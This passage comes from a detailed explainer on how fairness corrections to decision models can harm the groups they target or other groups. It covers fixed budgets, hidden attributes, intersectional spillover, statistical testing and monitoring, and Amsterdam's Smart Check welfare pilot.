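The methods therefore usually helped the group they were meant to help, which Zietlow and colleagues had not found with images. Model capacity may explain the difference. The corrected tabular models still misclassified an average of 9% of their training examples, so there were training errors for the methods to act on. Selection rates also changed in the same direction on training data and new data.

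Reweighting lowered the privileged group's selection rate by an average of 4.3 percentage points and raised the other group's by 3.6. In one task, Fair-SMOTE, which adds synthetic training examples, cut the privileged group's true positive rate from 54% to 18%.

Chen, Li and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum, but their figures do not show that one group's gains required the other's losses. The experiment did not limit how many people a model could select. Their results also conflict less with Mittelstadt and colleagues' argument than they seem to. The 2025 study uses "levelling down" only when the unprivileged group gains nothing, while Mittelstadt and colleagues use it for any avoidable loss to the better-served group, even if the other group gains.

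### Correcting only one group

To avoid the losses, Chen, Li and colleagues tried using MirrorFair to correct only the unprivileged group's results, keeping the original model's decisions for the privileged group. MirrorFair trains a second model on a copy of the data with the protected attribute reversed and combines the two models' predictions.

Correcting only the unprivileged group, rather than both groups, gave the privileged group a higher selection rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and a lower rate in one. The unprivileged group's selection rate was about the same in 31 tasks. Accuracy was similar in 28 tasks, better in two and worse in two. But the gap in selection rates was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one, because the privileged group's rate no longer moved towards the unprivileged group's.

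The one-sided correction also raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when MirrorFair corrected both groups. Chen, Li and colleagues call the 1-point difference marginal. For an organisation that starts with no correction, however, the relevant increase is 3.3 points, or 33 extra places per 1,000 applicants.

They did not test the method with a fixed number of places, but arithmetic shows what would happen. Suppose a training programme has 400 places and 1,000 applicants:

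| | Privileged group (600 applicants) | Unprivileged group (400 applicants) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| One-sided correction | 280 | 153 | 433 |
| After an equal percentage cut | 259 | 141 | 400 |

The programme has to turn away 33 of the people the corrected model selects. If it cuts both groups by the same percentage, the unprivileged group gains 21 places and the privileged group loses 21. If it turns away only members of the unprivileged group, that group gains nothing. A one-sided correction therefore avoids losses only if the organisation can pay for more places.

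### Equal shares of a fixed budget

Fixed budgets also change what a minimum rate can achieve. In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) define maximal levelling up as making the largest harm to any group as small as possible. They prove that, with a fixed number of places, this produces equal harm in every group, assuming that selecting more members of a group always reduces its harm. Any unused place could go to the worst-off group. If all places were in use but harms were unequal, moving places from better-off groups to the worst-off would reduce the largest harm, so it is as small as possible only when the harms are equal.

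In the cancer example, a hospital that cannot add scans cannot guarantee that both groups reach 80%. The highest minimum it can offer is 78%, by moving 200 scans from the better-served group to the other. This is also the result preferred earlier for its accuracy. If the hospital could afford more scans, 120 patients in the better-served group would be losing a diagnosis unnecessarily. Under a fixed budget, their loss allows 80 more diagnoses in the other group. Cancelling scans and leaving the appointments empty would still be levelling down, as Goethals and colleagues point out.

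The precision lost by equalising rates between groups also depends on how many people an organisation can select. Goethals and colleagues compared the most accurate allocation with a fair one of the same size, selecting from 1% to 100% of people. Averaged over that range on the Adult data, requiring equal selection rates lowered precision by 2.5 percentage points, and requiring equal true positive rates lowered it by 0.9. On most of the six data sets, the loss was greatest when few people could be selected, but on law students' records it was greatest when most people could be.

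They also changed the number of people selected by models corrected with standard methods, and the gap in selection rates between groups varied widely. A hospital that corrects its model but later loses a scanner and can scan fewer patients should measure the gap again.

### How a hidden attribute can harm the group it should help

Even a perfectly trained model can level down, according to Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) in *Fairness May Backfire*. Their theory compares the most accurate possible model with the most accurate possible fair one, so flawed training cannot explain the result. They consider three fairness criteria (equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates) and treat selection as a benefit. The disadvantaged group is the one with the lower rate before the correction.

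If the model can use the protected attribute in decisions, closing the gap never lowers the disadvantaged group's selection rate or raises the other group's. Precision can only fall in the disadvantaged group and only rise in the other. A lender might therefore approve more applicants from the disadvantaged group but see a larger share of them default, which could make the group look riskier in future data.

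The guarantee disappears if the model cannot use the attribute. For equal selection rates, the best fair model then selects a person with features x if

P(outcome | x) > t + λ · [P(advantaged | x) / P(advantaged) − P(disadvantaged | x) / P(disadvantaged)]

Here t is the original threshold and λ sets the strength of the correction. The expression in brackets is positive if a person's features are more typical of the advantaged group, which raises that person's threshold. The threshold falls for people whose features are more typical of the disadvantaged group. Some people resemble the group they do not belong to, and Yang, Chang and Chen call them masked candidates.

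For example, a lender might see only which district an applicant lives in and approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying:

| District | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 55% |
| Centre | 200 | 200 | 90% |
| South | 200 | 500 | 10% |
| Port | 200 | 200 | 5% |

The lender approves everyone in North and Centre, who make up 60% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group. Rejecting everyone in North would lower both approval rates to 20% and add 50 mistakes, while approving everyone in South would raise both to 80% and add 560. The most accurate fair model therefore rejects everyone in North, including the 100 members of the disadvantaged group who live there. These masked candidates lose their loans because most of their neighbours belong to the advantaged group.

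The result reverses if people in North have a 90% chance of repaying and people in South have a 45% chance. Rejecting people in North would then add 400 mistakes, while approving people in South would add only 70, so both groups' approval rates rise to 80%. In general, both groups lose if the decisions that add the fewest mistakes when changed are approvals of people who resemble the advantaged group, and both gain if those decisions are rejections of people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

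If the lender in the original example could use the attribute, it could equalize approval rates at 30% by rejecting 300 more members of the advantaged group in North and nobody else. That would spare the masked candidates but would not help the disadvantaged group. The theorem guarantees only that the disadvantaged group's approval rate will not fall, so levelling down is still possible.

For lenders, using the attribute protects the disadvantaged group's rate but is also more likely to be unlawful. The theory assumes two groups and no limit on how many people the model can select. If a lender has to make exactly 900 loans, approval rates cannot fall in both groups, although true positive rates still can.

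### Groups nobody targeted

A correction can also harm people who differ in an attribute that the developer did not measure. Suppose four equally large groups apply for a benefit, and a developer closes the gap between men and women:

| | White men | Non-white men | White women | Non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected before | 60% | 45% | 45% | 30% |
| Selected after | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

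The selection rate is now 45% for both sexes, but the gap between white and non-white applicants has doubled, from 15 to 30 percentage points. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) describes how reject-option classification can cause this, because it changes decisions for people close to the threshold, who often belong to a favoured group on one attribute and a disfavoured group on another. Correcting for sex then takes places from non-white men and gives them to white women.

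Checking sex and race separately can miss disparities between combinations of the two. Suppose white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women are equally numerous, and a model selects 20% each of white men and non-white women but 80% each of non-white men and white women. The selection rate would be 50% for men, women, white people and non-white people. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. Testing every combination becomes harder as attributes are added, because ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, many of which will contain very few people.

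To measure the harm to attributes that nobody targeted, Chen, Sarro and colleagues applied 11 methods to five data sets with two protected attributes each. They corrected for one attribute and measured the gap for the other, in 120 combinations of task, model and fairness measure. These are the results for five of the methods:

| Method | Other gap widened | Widened significantly, with a large effect |
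|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject-option classification | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Equalized odds by randomised decisions | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 11 methods | 57.5% | 29.1% |

The first column counts any widening of the average gap, however small. A method with no real effect on the other attribute would widen its gap about half the time by chance, so the 49.2% for reweighting is not a concern. The second column is better evidence, and it shows that some methods do serious damage and others very little. But a method with a low average can still do damage in a particular project. After Amsterdam reweighted its welfare data, the model's bias shifted to parents, women and Dutch nationals.

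The risk may depend on how the two attributes are related. If every woman in the data were non-white and every man white, correcting for sex would also correct for race. Chen, Sarro and colleagues found that the other gap widened less often when membership of the two privileged groups was more positively correlated. Across ten tasks, the rank correlation between how often the gap widened and how correlated the memberships were was −0.64.

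That is weak evidence, because the ten tasks come from only five data sets and the attributes were almost unrelated in all of them, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10. Two medical data sets had nearly the same correlation, but the other gap widened in about 69% of cases on the first and 50% on the second. A positive correlation between two attributes is not enough to show that a correction is safe.

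Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* that adding or removing training examples to correct one relationship alters the correlations between all the features and the label. Their method instead changes the recorded protected attribute of some privileged people with favourable labels. If 400 of 1,000 privileged people and 200 of 1,000 others had favourable labels, it would record about 143 of the 400 as members of the other group. About 30% of each group would then have favourable labels, and everybody's other features would stay the same. When the method targeted several protected attributes together, it cut the largest gaps between subgroups by 30% to 50% on average, depending on the measure.

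Targeting both attributes from the start may reduce accuracy only slightly more than targeting one. In Chen, Sarro and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by an average of 2.4% when methods corrected for two attributes and 2.1% when they corrected for one. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 1.7% and 0.8% respectively. Reweighting by combined groups narrowed the largest gap between subgroups in 90% of cases, while reject-option classification did so in only 7%. Reject-option classification had done well in *Where to Intervene?*, so a method that reliably closes one gap may be a poor choice when several attributes matter.

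### Spillover in language models

Spillover also occurs in language models, although the evidence comes from test questions and not from decisions about people. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models from 2023 and 2024 to avoid gender bias. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, including age, religion and disability.

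Half of the questions were ambiguous. In one, parents were choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the question was which teacher was bad. The correct answer was that nobody could tell, because there was no further information.

Across ambiguous and clear questions combined, accuracy improved for most attributes. On ambiguous questions alone, however, all three models became significantly less accurate about physical appearance, and accuracy also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

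A wrong answer to an ambiguous question means the model chose a person or group instead of saying that it could not tell. Accuracy does not show whether it chose the stereotyped answer, so the models may have become more biased or just more likely to guess. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may respond differently to the same training.

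## Testing an adjusted model before and during use

A correction can pass its own fairness test and still harm a group that the test left out, or stop working when different people apply. An office can check for both problems in five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, write down the fairness criterion, the largest acceptable gap and the smallest group to test.
2. Using records that played no part in training, tuning or setting thresholds, count each group's right and wrong decisions under the old model and the adjusted one.
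3. Repeat the counts for groups that the correction did not target, including combinations such as older women.
4. Run the model on current cases without letting its output affect anyone.
5. Put the model into use, measure the gap on a fixed schedule and follow a written rule for when to stop.

Step 2 needs fresh records because a model that looked best out of many probably owes part of its small gap to luck.

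### How precisely a test can measure a gap

For the gap between two groups' false positive rates, the 95% confidence interval is the measured gap plus or minus

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of innocent people tested. With 100 people per group and rates near 20%, the margin is about 11 percentage points. A measured gap of 8 points would then fit a true gap anywhere from −3 to 19. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 490 people per group.

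The 490 people needed from each group must all be innocent, so with base rates of 40% and 20%, the welfare office would have to test about 820 members of group A and 610 of group B. For true positive rates near 70%, a 5-point margin would require about 650 overpaid people per group, which means testing about 3,200 members of B.

The office can conclude that a gap is within its tolerance only if the whole interval around the measured gap is within that tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points and 490 innocent people in each group, even a measured gap of zero barely passes, and a measured gap of 4 points is inconclusive.

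Comparing one group before and after a correction is more precise, because the same people appear in both counts. Suppose the correction removes the flags of 30 of A's 600 innocent members and flags 6 others, so the false positive rate falls 4 points, from 20% to 16%. Treating the two rates as separate samples gives a margin of error of 4.3 points, so the fall could be chance. An interval based on the 36 people whose decisions changed has a margin of 1.9 points.

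Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, simulated audits to measure how often different rules lead to the wrong response. Acting on the size of the gap alone gave false alarms in 37% of the audits that needed no action and missed 16% of those that did. A rule that also considered the width of the interval around the gap and the number of true cases in the smaller group cut these error rates to 4% and 5%.

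In 38 audits of benchmark data, the simple rule recommended a correction 32 times and the fuller rule 8 times. In 20 of the other cases, the fuller rule recommended collecting more data first. Waiting for more data is sensible if the data arrive soon, but any real gap continues to affect people in the meantime. The fuller rule also did poorly when real bias was rare, because it delayed decisions too long while evidence was collected.

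### Small and intersecting groups

The COMPAS data have six racial groups, three age bands and two sexes, which makes 36 combinations. Testing each at the 95% level would produce about two false alarms even if the model treated every group alike. A stricter level reduces false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect.

The formula above also breaks down for small counts. If a model flags none of 20 innocent people, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which the model-testing toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for rates, runs from 0 to 16% for the same data.

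Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use the ordinary formula only if there are at least 30 selected and 30 unselected people both inside and outside the group. Otherwise they simulate the range of gaps that fit the counts. They also calculated when a group is too small to test. If a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, for the result to be statistically significant, because the chance of 35 rejections in a row at that rate is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. In a smaller group, the test could not rule out chance even if the model rejected every member.

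The tiny groups that distorted Narla's COMPAS results can account for most of a measured gap. In one model, leaving them out cut the equalized-odds gap from 100 percentage points to 30.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a subgroup's gap that exceeds its sampling uncertainty. This avoids mistaking chance variation for a real gap, but a group too small to test then counts as zero, the same as a group with no gap. An office should list such groups as untested and either combine several years of records or review their cases by hand.

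### When protected attributes are missing

An office that does not record ethnicity can still compare the model's results across neighbourhoods, check calibration overall or ask a sample of applicants to state their ethnicity. BISG, a common alternative in the United States, uses a person's surname and location to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six racial and ethnic categories.

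Estimating people's group membership adds error to the measured rates. If a model flags 30% of one group and 10% of another of equal size, and the estimation method assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates are 26% and 14%, so a 20-point gap is measured as 12 points.

Errors in assigning people to groups can exaggerate a gap if they are not random. Suppose 800 of the first group's 1,000 members live in districts where most people belong to that group, and the model flags 35% of them but only 10% of the 200 who live elsewhere. If the method assigns those 200 to the second group, the measured rates are 35% and 10%, an apparent gap of 25 points.

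*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that keeps the probabilities, because earlier research found that placing each person in a single category adds more error. But probabilities do not always help. In the example with random errors, each person would count as 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and the measured gap would shrink to 7 points. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that inferred race can distort an audit even when the method classifies most individuals correctly.

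If the office knows the true ethnicity of a sample of people, it can estimate the method's error rates and correct for them. In the first example, the true rates a and b satisfy 0.8a + 0.2b = 26% and 0.2a + 0.8b = 14%, which gives 30% and 10%. This correction works only if, within each true group, the model flags misclassified people as often as those classified correctly, which is not the case in the second example.

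### Why a fair test result may not last

Test records usually come from the same files as the training data, so they describe past applicants, who can differ from new ones.

The base rate may change. Suppose simpler forms halve the base rate in group B to 10%, but overpaid and innocent people look the same as before. The model still flags 60% of overpaid members and 10% of innocent ones. Among 1,000 members, it now makes 60 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so precision falls from 60% to 40%.

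The mix of applicants may also change, as it did in Amsterdam, where the training data did not match the people who later applied for welfare. In an earlier example, 80 members of group B had a calibrated score of 0.75, 120 had 0.5 and the rest averaged 0.1. If the number at 0.5 doubles and the number in the lowest-scoring group falls by 120, B's false positive rate rises from 10% to 19%, even though the scores are still calibrated.

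Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups whose features differ. They suggest also comparing the groups after weighting them to have a similar mix of features.

Recent experiments have tested corrected models on new populations:

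- Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, trained income models on Californians and tested them in 11 other states. Two standard corrections selected too few people in states with a high share of white residents. The researchers' own method, which combines models trained on different mixes of the groups, stayed closest to the intended selection rate in every state. This concerns how many people a model selects overall, which can drift even if the gap between groups stays small.
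- *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) reports a similar test on health insurance, with 5,000 people from each of eight states. Three existing corrections gave nearly the same results as an uncorrected model in every state. Coverage differed little between groups to begin with, so there was not much to correct.
- In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the racial gap in true positive rates varied between 1 and 8 percentage points across test years, with the largest changes in a simulated recession. Recalibrating the scores by group narrowed the average gap in selection rates by 2.6 points without changing AUC.
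- Inácio and colleagues also trained models on loan data that arrived in small batches. Reweighting, which had often ranked second for fairness with fixed data, never made the top two, while a constraint on selection rates still came first in 15 of the 16 simulated markets. The two methods used different learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference.

### Outcomes recorded only for some people

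A bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It does not affect selection rates, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure other gaps between groups only among accepted people. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), measuring only accepted people may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for instance if people denied bail would not have reoffended.

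In group B, the welfare office investigated the 200 people it flagged and found 120 overpayments. It doesn't know how many of the other 800 were overpaid, so the true positive rate could be anywhere from 13% to 100%. Suppose it investigates a random 100 of them and finds 10 overpayments. It then probably missed between 44 and 140 overpayments among all 800, which puts the true positive rate between 46% and 73%. However, this check puts 90 people who were not overpaid through an investigation.

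A developer can instead train a second model to fill in the missing outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) explains that this usually assumes the recorded features account for who was selected. If a loan officer turned people down because of an impression nobody wrote down, accepted applicants with similar files are a poor guide to whether the rejected ones would have repaid.

### Trials without consequences

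In a silent trial, the model scores current cases but staff do not see the results. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials as a safe way to see how a model performs on data that naturally differs from its training data.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. From January to June 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to the heart services. The hospital hid the predictions from clinicians and later compared them with the actual stays. If the patients had belonged to two groups of equal size, each with a rate near 20%, the hospital could have measured the gap between the two rates to within 5 percentage points using all six months of data, or to within 12 points using one month's.

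A hospital learns every patient's length of stay, whatever the model predicts. A welfare office would have to investigate some people whom only the new model flags to check its predictions, so its trial would affect those people. A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to the scores. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, notes that health care has no formal guidance for these trials.

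### Monitoring and stopping rules

Once the model is in use, the office should track the gap itself and not just overall accuracy. Testing the gap every week at the 95% level is too sensitive, since it would raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. A method called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses over time. In Narla's version, the allowed gap is 0.10, with a further 0.01 of slack, and each measurement updates a running total:

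new total = max(0, old total + gap − 0.11)

The monitor raises an alert when the total passes 0.10. A steady gap of 0.16 triggers the alert at the third measurement, and a steady gap of 0.12 triggers it at the eleventh.

Narla tried this on 21 combinations of model and data. In nine, the alert came within two measurements, because the correction had never brought the gap below 0.10. In five, it came seven or eight measurements after a simulated deterioration began, and in the other seven it never came. The simulation set the size of each deterioration, so these results don't measure how often real models get worse.

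A monitor also has to balance false alarms against delay in detecting real changes. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing medical models, reports both the average time before a false alarm and the time it takes to detect a real change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes a test that looks for a decline in any subgroup above a minimum size, so the office does not have to guess which subgroup will be affected.

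The alert must lead to a definite action. A welfare office could decide to stop using the model for new cases as soon as the total passes 0.10, and allow only a named official to restart it. The rule should also state how staff will choose cases in the meantime, because the old method may be less fair than the model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, change or retire their models.

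### Moving the threshold or retraining the model

After an alert, the office has to find out what changed, since a new threshold cannot repair a model that ranks people in the wrong order. It can compare old and new cases within each group:

| What the new cases show | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Each score still means the same risk, but error rates or the number of flags are wrong | A badly placed threshold, or a different mix of applicants | Move the threshold |
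| AUC is unchanged, but the risk at every score has risen or fallen | A new base rate | Recalibrate the scores, then check the threshold |
| People with the same features now have different outcomes, and the ranking is worse | A changed relation between features and outcome | Retrain on recent cases |
| One feature suddenly has different values and a different relation to the outcome | A change in how staff record it | Correct the data |

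*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains that AUC stays the same if only the base rate changes, so a real change in AUC means something other than the base rate has changed. A change in the mix of applicants can also change AUC, so the office still has to compare outcomes for similar people.

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) automates this comparison with two classifiers trained to distinguish old records from new ones. One uses only the features, and the other also uses the outcome. If the second does better, the relation between features and outcome has probably changed. In three sets of artificial tests, the method perfectly separated this kind of change from a change in the features alone, but it can give a false signal if the first classifier is too simple.

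Both kinds of change can happen together. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of simple claims and 30% of complex ones. If complex claims rise from 20% to 50% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 14% to 20%. If the error rate on complex claims also rises to 40%, the overall rate reaches 25%. The new mix of claims accounts for 6 points of the 11-point increase, and the changed relation accounts for the other 5.

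Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use this split to search for subgroups with large declines. Before the search, the user chooses the smallest subgroup size and the smallest decline that matter. The method does not need protected attributes, but the subgroups it finds may not match protected groups.

When a model trained on Nebraska data to predict whether people have public health insurance was applied to Louisiana, its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up half the population. Retraining the model for everyone raised AUC from 0.69 to 0.73 but made predictions worse in another subgroup, where AUC was 0.42. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, and only for demographic features, raised overall AUC to 0.75. The estimates for the smaller subgroups are very uncertain, but they still justify repeating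 the group counts after any retraining.

In a second case, a model that predicts hospital readmissions lost 6.1% of its accuracy when transferred to another hospital, and 15.4% in one subgroup. The search pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted differently from their records. After the researchers corrected that feature, the change in patients' recorded features no longer caused a significant decline in accuracy in any subgroup.

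## How Amsterdam's corrected welfare model turned against other groups

Amsterdam's welfare department tested a model for bias before using it, corrected it and tested it again. It then ran a pilot and stopped when the pilot went badly. The original version had wrongly flagged men and foreign nationals more often than women and Dutch nationals. In the pilot, the corrected version wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

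The model, called Smart Check, scored new applications for social assistance, and a high score could burden the applicant with an investigation. Most of the detailed evidence comes from a joint project by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) includes interviews with the people involved. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned totals for each group.

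### What the city wanted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Payments may be late during an investigation. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations, have a larger share of them end in rejection, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to protect people from debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4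 million a year.

Applications flagged by Smart Check went to human reviewers rather than being rejected automatically. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer checks whether a flagged application really needs investigating, another investigates it, and an official from a different department makes the decision.

Rotterdam's earlier welfare model was an example of what to avoid. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank existing welfare recipients based on 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. In an earlier investigation, Lighthouse Reports found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents and young people, among others. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it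 only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. The city's code included a check for over-represented groups, but Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it.

Amsterdam's model had 15 features, such as previous benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode.

### How Smart Check calculated a score

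Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. In its simplest form,

score = σ(b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅))

where b is a starting value, each f is a curve learned from the data, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training goes through the features in turn, many times over. At each turn it fits a very small decision tree to one feature, aiming at the errors that remain, and adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve.

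Suppose the starting value is −0.2, a previous application adds 0.3, the applicant's assets subtract 0.1 and several addresses on file add 0.5. If the other features contribute nothing, the total is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. The city's threshold was 0.56, so the model flags the application. If the addresses had added only 0.1, the score would have been 0.52 and the model would not have flagged it.

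An official can therefore see which feature pushed an application over the threshold. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, doubt that this helps applicants much, because how the model arrives at each contribution remains opaque. The sum also does not show whether a feature such as the number of addresses acts as a proxy for nationality.

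The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn any bias in the caseworkers' judgements.

More than 50% of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The first figure counts confirmed cases among people already under investigation, while the second counts people sent for investigation. If fewer than half of that 7% turn out to have done anything wrong, confirmed cases make up less than 3.5% of everyone. Smart Check had learned to tell useful investigations from wasted ones among existing suspects, but in live use it had to find a few cases among all applicants.

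### The first test

In May 2022 the city's analysts found that the original model was biased. They had run it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts had re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The first four rows below give Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, and the last two follow from them.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
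|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate (derived) | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate (derived) | 44% | 59% |

The base rate is one minus the ratio of the false positive share to the false positive rate, which gives 1 − 13.70 / 25.86 = 47% for Dutch applicants and 1 − 17.68 / 43.88 = 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Subtracting the wrong flags from all flags shows that 20.9% of Dutch applicants and 35.4% of non-Dutch applicants were correctly flagged. Dividing these shares by the base rates gives the true positive rates.

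Both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grounds for complaint. Among people whose applications did not need investigating, the model flagged non-Dutch applicants at 1.7 times the rate of Dutch applicants. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (40%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33%).

The gap was wider for applicants with a non-Western nationality, who were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

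### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups because needless investigations do harm, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. The city could also calculate the false positive share from the flagged applications that experts had checked.

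However, the chosen measure made the bias look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged if the comparison covers everyone in each group, but 70% more likely if it covers only those with nothing to investigate. Equalizing the first measure would not have closed the second gap. Because 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants had something to investigate, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate (0.53 / 0.40).

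### What reweighting changed

The team expected the city to cancel the project unless they could correct the bias, so they reweighted the training data in the same direction as the standard reweighing formula. Cases worth investigating counted for more if the person had a Western nationality and for less if they had a non-Western one. The reverse applied to cases not worth investigating. The team did not try to correct any other gap.

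In testing, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as intended. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. According to its Algorithm Register entry, it treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

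The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and a calculation shows why this was likely. If reweighting had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups and left the correct flags unchanged, the false discovery rate would be 15 / 35.9 = 42% for Dutch applicants and 15 / 50.4 = 30% for non-Dutch ones, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 6.

Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and reweighting also widened that difference. The city did not notice because its bias analysis left out whether applicants had children.

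Lighthouse Reports' claim that both trade-offs are unavoidable is stronger than the mathematics supports. The impossibility theorems rule out closing every gap at once, but narrowing one gap does not have to widen all the others. For example, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants and more Dutch ones also brings the selection rates closer together. The theorems also don't imply that correcting for nationality must harm parents. If the city had measured the effect on parents, it could have looked for weights that avoided the harm.

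Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials about this kind of problem in a letter before the pilot. He argued that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that this unfairness would be hard to detect.

### The pilot

From June to August 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and the investigations now had real consequences. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives April as the pilot's start. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

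The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. The table shows which group had the worse result at each stage.

| | Nationality | Gender | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women | Not measured |
| Original model, first test | Non-Dutch | Men | Parents |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Men | Parents, by a wider margin |
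| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women | Parents |

The model also failed at its main task. Investigations increased, and according to Lighthouse Reports they were hardly more likely to find a problem than those that caseworkers had started. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective".

The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. The city reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive, but it gives no figures. The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing because it draws on outcome data that the city itself processed and matches what officials said in interviews. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias analysis.

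In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot.

### What could have caused the reversal

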